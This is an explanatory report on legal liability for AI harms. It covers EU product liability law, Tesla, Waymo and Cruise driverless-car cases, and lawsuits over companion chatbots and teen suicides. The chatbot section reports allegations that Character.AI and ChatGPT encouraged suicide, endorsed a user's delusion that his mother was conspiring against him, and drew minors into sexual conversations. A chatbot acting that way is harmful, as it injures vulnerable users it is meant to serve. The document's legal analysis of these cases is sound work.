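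In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might use it for a failure in a model that nobody fully understands. But the test is what science could have revealed, not what the company knew, so a failure that ordinary testing would have caught shouldn't qualify. Finland does not allow the defence at all.

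### Why the AI Act's delay also affects lawsuits

The presumption that a product is defective if it violates safety requirements connects liability to the AI Act. If the Act's high-risk duties applied and the triage company had never checked its data for bias against women, the patient could point to that violation, and the company would have to prove that its software was safe. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, so people injured before the duties take effect cannot use such a violation as evidence.

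Triage software is one of the less serious cases, because medical-device law already imposes safety requirements that an injured person could use in a claim. Software that only ranks emergency calls may fall outside that law, and people harmed by it would depend more on the other presumptions in product liability law.

Breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption, because the standard is not mandatory, but it may help the patient show that the company failed to meet a mandatory requirement. Following a standard does not protect a company from liability either, because software can meet every standard and still be less safe than patients are entitled to expect. The directive therefore contains no general safe harbour of the kind Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe.

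### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive has to become national law before people can use it against a company. By early December 2026, at least five of the 27 member states had passed such laws: Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia. The number may be higher, because Reed Smith's survey of all 27 dates from late summer. Twelve countries had drafts at that time, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

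Several governments will miss the 9 December deadline or only just meet it. In late November, Wolf Theiss found that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had not yet adopted their laws. Sweden's bill would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Until a late country's new law takes effect, patients there have to rely on older national law, unless the new law applies retroactively, as Bulgaria's draft would.

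The directive generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but some differences remain. The amount a victim gets for pain and suffering depends on national law. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the test of when proof is too difficult, which would help claimants. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

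### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless people use it only for work, and to data, unless people use it for work at all. Covington (2025), another law firm, expects the wider scope to lead to more claims. Several of the harms in earlier sections remain outside it:

- **Discrimination.** An applicant whom biased software rejects has suffered no injury of a kind the directive recognises.
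- **Invasion of privacy.** Someone whose photograph ends up in a face-recognition database can't claim for that alone.
- **Purely financial loss.** ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.
- **Damage to business property.** A firm whose office computers a worm has wrecked can't use the directive.

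If the triage software scores two women too low because they are women, and one suffers heart damage while the other waits three hours and recovers fully, only the first has a claim under the directive. The second may have a claim under equality law, or under European privacy law if her personal data was misused, but neither gives her the directive's presumptions of defect and causation.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

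In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based lawsuits for any harm that national law recognises, including discrimination and financial loss. Claimants could have used it against deployers as well as developers.

Under the proposal, a person harmed by a high-risk system could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence, even before suing. If the company refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. The proposal also made it easier to link a careless act to what an AI system later did. Suppose an employer ignored the instructions for its hiring software, and the software rejected an applicant. If she proved the employer's fault and showed that it had probably influenced the rejection, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the rejection.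 She would still have had to prove that the rejection harmed her.

The proposal was modest, because a company that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing, and applicants who never suspected that software was involved would not have asked for evidence. But the disclosure rule would have let European applicants find out, before committing to years of litigation, whether a tool had scored them.

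The Commission announced the withdrawal in early 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the decision as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation, because fines under the Act don't go to the people harmed. It is also weak on prevention, because the Omnibus postponed the most relevant duties.

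Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers the closest equivalent, software that injures a consumer. Her argument that a new law should also cover testing and development is stronger, because the directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. It does not cover a model that causes damage while still in the laboratory. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over that case.

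## Driver assistance and driverless cars: three instruments on one harm

People hurt in a car crash know it immediately, and usually know which car hit them. Police record the scene, the car stores data about its speed and controls, and an insurer often pays at least part of the loss. By Shavell's four tests, lawsuits should work far better here than in hiring. But they still depend on evidence that the carmaker holds, and few companies could pay for the damage if a fault made thousands of cars crash at once.

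Much depends on whether a person is supposed to be in charge. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it constantly. Driverless cars, such as the robotaxis run by Google's sister company Waymo, drive without supervision within a limited area.

### Who does what on American roads

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but they do not specify how well software must drive. Carmakers certify their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate defects after cars are sold and order recalls. In late 2025 it was investigating about 3 million Teslas over traffic-signal violations, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*.

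In 2021 NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars. They originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and a 2025 amendment gave them five. The reports can alert the agency to a defect, but they are a poor way to compare companies because they don't include miles driven, and because carmakers whose cars transmit data automatically hear about more crashes than other carmakers do.

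Some states require permits for driverless cars. In California, a robotaxi company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles and another from the Public Utilities Commission. Either agency can suspend its permit within weeks of a crash, years before a jury would hear the case.

Motor insurance, compulsory in almost every state, pays for most ordinary crashes. Many states require only about $25,000 of cover for each injured person, so someone with severe injuries has good reason to sue the carmaker as well. The right to do so, which now extends even to pedestrians, began with a car case. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided in the early twentieth century, let people sue a manufacturer from which they had bought nothing. Before that, only the dealer could have sued Buick over a defective car.

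Sharkey, a law professor, also values such lawsuits because they force the disclosure of evidence. Regulators of a new technology rarely know enough to write good standards, and this evidence can help them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee, the driver in the 2019 Florida crash, had repeatedly ignored Autopilot's warnings to pay attention. After enough ignored warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off, but McGee could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it.

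Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The main questions left were whether Tesla had designed the system badly and failed to warn drivers about it. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more safety features:

- geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on the road where the crash happened;
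- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The jury put the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $19.5 million for Naibel Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo, on top of the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs.

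In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If only Tesla's share of the compensation counts, the limit is $127.7 million and the punitive award is $72 million too high. If the couple's whole loss counts, as Bloom held, the limit is about $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, cites a Florida Supreme Court ruling in a tobacco case that used the defendant's share. A reduction therefore seems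 quite possible even if Tesla loses the rest of its appeal.

### Does meeting every standard excuse a carmaker?

The Chamber of Commerce also argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages, because its car met or exceeded every industry standard of 2019. Florida courts typically don't award punitive damages against manufacturers that comply with industry standards, and in 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case for this reason.

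Compliance is weak evidence of care when the standards don't address the danger. In 2019 no federal standard specified where a driver-assistance system could operate or how it should check that the driver was paying attention. Few cars had the three features the plaintiffs wanted, as the Chamber points out, but at least two of them were feasible. General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways.

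A more troubling objection is that Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance, since nobody claims that an ordinary car needs it. If driver assistance saves lives overall, liability that discourages it could lead to more deaths. But the system can also lead drivers to stop watching the road, and a carmaker that adds this danger should have to control it. The Chamber would leave such design choices to engineers and safety regulators, but its argument is weaker because the regulators have not written a rule.

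The punitive damages are also nearly twice the $105 million maximum that the government can fine a carmaker for a related series of safety violations. The Chamber treats this as a sign that the award is excessive. The gap also means that a large carmaker can face a bigger penalty from a jury than from its regulator.

Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several other cases. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reported in September that the company had avoided another jury trial. In that case, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine on a California highway at about 70 miles per hour in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and the settlement terms are secret. Settlements like this weaken Sharkey's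 argument about information, because regulators and other victims may never see the evidence.

Even in the Florida case, the plaintiffs nearly went without important evidence. Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reported that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

### What Cruise left out

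Regulators had a similar problem with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The department learned of it later from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had meant to play the whole video rather than describe the dragging, but that internet problems may have kept some officials from seeing it all. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

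The sanctions came from four authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine that November, after Cruise admitted to filing a false report.

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company that lost over $3 billion in 2023. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned the next month. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

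Like New York employers with bad audit results, Cruise had the most reason to be vague about its worst failure. California found out about the dragging because the car had recorded it and another agency knew. A rule requiring companies to submit the raw recording with every serious crash report would have left Cruise less room to omit anything. Permits made the reporting duty matter because California could stop the cars as soon as it lost trust in the company.

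### Britain's combined scheme

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval before use, a responsible company and independent investigation. The government must authorise a car as self-driving before anyone uses it that way, under safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of a careful and competent human. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", remains responsible for how the car drives. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for robots and other AI with a physical body, suggests defining such a responsible party more widely.

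Under an earlier act, from 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured when the car is driving itself. A victim would not have to prove a software defect before getting paid, whereas proving one took the Florida plaintiffs more than six years. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. According to the policy group interface, responsibility moves from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as vehicles become more autonomous.

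The 2024 act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes to find their causes without assigning blame. A recent crash in Katy, Texas, shows why this helps. A Tesla crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Global News, *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says*, 2026).

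This does not settle the lawsuit, because the jury in McGee's case held Tesla partly responsible even though he was also pressing the accelerator when he crashed. But lawyers can use the board's factual findings, so the court will not have to rely on the driver's account or Tesla's. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of court.

Most of the British scheme has yet to be tested. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi services under special permits from spring 2026. The 2018 insurance rule is already in force, but it covers only vehicles the government has listed as self-driving.

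### When a company should pay more than the harm it caused

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, ask how much a company should pay when its partly autonomous product injures bystanders. In their economic model, the product can cause ordinary accidents and, more rarely, a disaster whose damages the company could not pay in full. The company decides how much control to give the software and how much to spend on safety research.

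Suppose a carmaker is deciding whether to let its software drive on a new type of road. Customers would pay $50,000 for every million miles the software drives there. The table gives invented figures for the expected harm to other people over those miles. The extreme disaster could be a faulty update that makes thousands of cars crash on the same day.

| Per million miles | Ordinary crashes | Extreme disaster | Total |
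|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Company's expected payment if liability equals ordinary harm | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Company's expected payment with higher liability for ordinary crashes | $55,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |

The software should not drive on these roads, because the harm exceeds what customers would pay. But the company would go ahead, because it would expect to pay only $35,000: a disaster would bankrupt it long before it had compensated everyone. Raising its liability for ordinary crashes to $55,000 adds the $25,000 it would otherwise not expect to pay, and so deters it from going ahead. Chen and Hua find that liability above the actual harm can make society better off in this way, even if it reduces safety research.

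The higher liability also rewards research that makes both ordinary crashes and disasters less likely. If a research project cuts the risk of each by a tenth, it prevents $6,000 of harm and saves the company $6,000. But a project that halves the risk of a disaster and does nothing about ordinary crashes prevents $15,000 of harm and saves the company only $2,500. If that project costs $10,000, the company will not pay for it, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs. Raising the charge for ordinary crashes further would not help, because the project does not prevent any of them.

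This is why, in the model, liability cannot secure the right amount of research against extreme risks. Chen and Hua add in the abstract of the *Economic Journal* version that regulation limiting such risks can work better. For cars, a regulator could require companies to try each update on a small part of the fleet first.

In a seminar on the model, Hua (2024) noted that the best level of liability differs for AI and human users even if they cause identical losses. One careless driver cannot crash thousands of cars at once, so a human driver's liability does not need to make up for damages left unpaid after a disaster.

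Punitive damages already make some companies pay more than the cost of the harm they caused. The $243 million award against Tesla is nearly twice the couple's entire loss. But juries award punitive damages for reckless conduct, in amounts nobody can predict, so the damages only roughly approximate the steady extra charge in the model.

Charging companies more than the harm they cause could also be an expensive way to compensate people. In a paper that Robinette introduced on a law blog, the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance. If strict liability makes companies insure the same injuries again, customers pay for the duplication through higher prices, and that cost could outweigh the gain in safety. Paying the extra charge to the state, like a fine, would avoid some of this duplication.

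### Who can take credit for safer driverless cars?

Waymo's researchers compared crashes over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

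Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found two bodily injury claims, where they would have expected about 26 from human drivers.

Waymo took part in all of this research, but the studies are large enough to make a large safety advantage hard to dismiss. There is much less evidence on deaths. About 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. The figures don't apply to driver assistance, where safety also depends on a human driver who may be distracted.

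Technical standards explain little of Waymo's good safety record, since the federal ones also apply to the same equipment in cars that people drive. Independent audits don't explain much of it either, because no federal rule requires them for driving software. Mandatory crash reports have at least made the results easier to check, since outsiders can compare Waymo's figures with what it reported to NHTSA.

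Liability is a more plausible cause. Waymo operates its own cars, so it can't blame a customer for failing to supervise them, and its parent company, Alphabet, can afford to pay. Waymo therefore bears most of the cost of the ordinary crashes it causes. Tesla shares the cost of its crashes with its customers, and in the Florida case the jury assigned McGee two thirds of the blame. California's permits give Waymo another reason to be careful, especially after what happened to Cruise.

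But Cruise faced the same liability and needed the same permits, so neither guarantees good engineering. No comparable fleet has operated without them, which makes their effect impossible to measure. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes easing the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future driverless cars. For Waymo, that would weaken one of the likelier reasons for its good record, and a company already much safer than human drivers has fewer crashes to pay for anyway.

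## Chatbots and self-harm: liability before standards

When driver assistance came onto American roads, a regulator could order recalls and demand crash reports. Companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, had no such regulator. In early 2024 no agency had to approve them, and no law set out how their makers should respond when a user talked about suicide. Lawsuits by bereaved parents became the first check on the chatbots' design, and California wrote rules later.

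### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app Character.AI in April 2023. He mainly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, including one that told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character.

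That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had built a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google hired the founders back.

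In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). As in Mobley's case, the allegations only had to be plausible at that stage. All but one of Garcia's claims survived, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

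The defendants argued that the app was not a product, so product liability could not apply. Courts don't usually treat ideas and expression as products. But Garcia also complained about the app's design: its characters imitated human mannerisms, and it had no age check, no way to exclude indecent content and no reporting tool. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). She let the product claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design.

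The main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's motion, which said courts had consistently used the amendment to dismiss such suits against media companies, even over a minor's suicide. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but didn't explain how they were alike. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage".

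A brief from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that a language model's output isn't speech because the model has no intent and nothing to express. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, since a constitutional defence is much less useful to a company that must first go through years of litigation. But whether the output is speech matters less to a claim about a missing age check than to a claim about what a character said.

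No higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts can follow or ignore.

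### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose case opened this reference, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They point out that OpenAI can block requests for copyrighted material and say it chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch of the model GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, which cut planned safety testing from months to a week.

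OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). This doesn't contradict the parents' main allegation, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still encourage suicide in another message.

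In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The group appears to include the Raines' case. In June a Canadian mother also sued OpenAI and Altman over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

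Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) summarises their complaints. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. California has sued separately over a different kind of harm, the break-in at Hugging Face.

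When a state sues over misleading safety claims, consumer-protection laws often let it seek penalties and a change in the company's conduct without proving that the claims caused a particular death. This gives the state an advantage over a parent who sues, but the penalties usually go to the state.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A family that sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The company had a duty to take reasonable care.
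2. It breached that duty. (In a product liability case, the family proves a defect instead.)
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is the easiest element to show after a death. Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and rarely held others liable unless they had custody of the person or a similar responsibility. Another judge could still reject a claim on that ground.

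Causation is much harder to prove. Suppose 20 million people use an app, and ten in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 2,000 deaths a year. If the app raises the number to 3,000, it is responsible for a third of the deaths. But each family has to show that the app more likely than not made the difference. If every family had only these figures, they would all lose, and the company would pay for none of the 1,000 extra deaths. Each family therefore needs evidence about its own child, above all the chat history.

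A plaintiff also has to connect the death to what the company did wrong. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o too briefly, the Raines may have to show that longer testing would have revealed the problem and led the company to fix it. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks courts can handle this, since they already relax the rules of proof when strict ones would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

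A company can also argue that the user's decision to die broke the chain of causation. As with misuse by criminals, the argument should be weaker if the act was foreseeable, for example because the company ignored clear signs that a user was suicidal. Sharkey notes that some courts have allowed product liability claims against social media platforms despite the role of users' own behaviour.

Two lawsuits over the same ChatGPT conversations show how much the user's own act can matter to liability. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. The federal case faces an extra difficulty because Soelberg's estate has to explain why OpenAI should answer for his own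 act, while Adams made no choice that the company could blame. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The last requirement, damage, excludes many users who are harmed but survive. Suppose a careless developer releases a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations, and the child suffers severe distress but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan concludes that the child would get nothing under existing negligence law. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI that does things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because people attached to an old model could then sue when the company retired it.

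### Negligence compared with product liability

Families usually plead both theories when they can, but the jury has to answer different questions.

| | Negligence | Product liability for a bad design |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury judges | The company's conduct | The product |
| Usual test | Would a reasonably careful company have acted this way? | Do the design's risks outweigh its benefits? |
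| Burden of proof | On the plaintiff | Usually on the plaintiff; in California the company must justify the design once the plaintiff has linked it to the harm |
| Main gap | Harm that a careful company causes anyway | Harm from a model that nobody sold or distributed |

Some courts apply a stricter test to designs and ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

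Garcia's complaint about the missing age check suits product liability well, because she can name a feature that would have made the app safer. The allegation that OpenAI rushed its tests fits less well. A model's responses emerge from training rather than being designed individually, and companies find the bad ones by testing. Ramakrishnan worries that a jury told to consider "an alternative design" would be confused about a skipped test or employees' failure to monitor how people were using the model.

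Ramakrishnan also expects problems with the rule that everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable. If a developer gave a model away and a hobbyist built a free app on it, a court that treated the developer as a distributor might have to treat the hobbyist the same way. Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. A federal judge has treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms themselves are not products. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability can supplement negligence but can't replace it. These gaps matter little to a family suing over a commercial chatbot, as long as the court lets the family argue both negligence and product liability.

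### The malfunction doctrine

Parents who can read every message a chatbot sent their son may still not know why it sent them, or whether the company skipped a test, ignored a warning or did everything it reasonably could. Finding out takes money, years and expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan says independent experts are hard to find because many people who test leading models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and need their permission to run tests.

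His solution is a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a plainly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to get the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, although the jury could still find that the company had been careful. US negligence law already has a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that don't normally happen unless someone was careless. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

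Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violated a clear expectation of safety. Either definition would cover a chatbot that urged a user to die.

One objection is that the public would learn less if plaintiffs could win more easily. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness uncover internal documents, which can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make a family with a good case bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs would still look for such documents, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages.

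Another difficulty is that even careful companies will have some failures. Suppose a careless company's chatbot encourages suicide in ten of every million conversations with suicidal users, and a careful company's does so in one. If both have the same number of such conversations, ten of every 11 failures come from the careless company, and the inference of carelessness is strong. If the careful company has 90% of the conversations, only ten of every 19 failures come from the careless one. This is a good reason to prefer the weaker version of the doctrine, in which the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to.

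Deciding what counts as encouragement can also be hard. In Sewell's last exchange, the character urged him to come home to it. Someone who knew he was thinking of suicide could read that as encouragement to die, but on its own it reads like part of a love story. A jury would have to consider what he had written earlier and what the company's systems could have noticed.

The doctrine also leaves the plaintiff to prove causation. Its main benefit would be larger settlements in clear cases, because a company could no longer count on a family running out of money before finding an expert.

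Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products, since a worrying test result can become evidence against them. The malfunction doctrine could partly offset this, because a company that had to explain a terrible conversation to a jury would want records showing that it had tested for such failures and fixed those it found.

### What the companies changed

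Both companies announced new safeguards on the day they were sued, and made larger changes later.

| Date | Lawsuit or law | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No suit yet | Character.AI's age rating of 12 and over ends |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources the same day |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes plans the same day to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach |
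| September 2025 | Garcia testifies in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s from late November |

Character.AI says it cares deeply about its users' safety, according to a report of the ruling carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. The timing suggests that the suits at least affected when the companies acted. But safeguards take more than a day to design, so the companies had probably been working on the first measures already. The age rating changed two months before Garcia sued, so that change can't be a response to her suit, though it may have been a response to Sewell's death.

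The ban on open-ended chats for minors is even harder to attribute. By then Character.AI faced several lawsuits, a new law in its home state and hostile publicity. Garcia (2025) had told senators that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The suits contributed to some of this pressure, because Garcia's complaint made the conversations public. They probably deserve some credit for the ban, but no one can say how much.

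The Kentucky Attorney General, who is suing Character.AI, says that the ban removed only one feature and that under-18s could still use another, Stories, to set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters. A list of new features also doesn't show whether fewer users were harmed.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after settling with Garcia. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed.

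Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs the court's approval.

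The company will therefore have about $45 million in cash from the sale, less than it owed when it filed for bankruptcy. By comparison, the jury in the Florida Tesla case put two victims' losses at $129 million. Suppose the bankruptcy costs $5 million, the company owes ordinary creditors $50 million, and injured users win claims worth $110 million that rank equally with those debts. The remaining $40 million would pay creditors and users 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $2.5 million. Any secured lenders would be paid first, leaving even less for the others, although insurance could add something.

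Garcia and the other families who settled in January were better placed because Google was also a defendant. Conway had allowed claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component, since it had allegedly contributed technology and fitted its computing services to the app, and that it had knowingly assisted in distributing a defective product. These rulings matter more since the bankruptcy. Shavell suggested extending liability to a richer party with some control over the risk, and a future plaintiff against Character.AI may have little hope of full payment without such a party to sue.

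The company declined only two years after Google's $2.7 billion deal, so people who rely on lawsuits may find little money left to collect. Garcia alleged that the deal had left behind "a shell of a company", which would mean that much of the value had gone before she sued. Requiring chatbot companies to carry insurance from the start would protect victims better than a court order after the money is gone.

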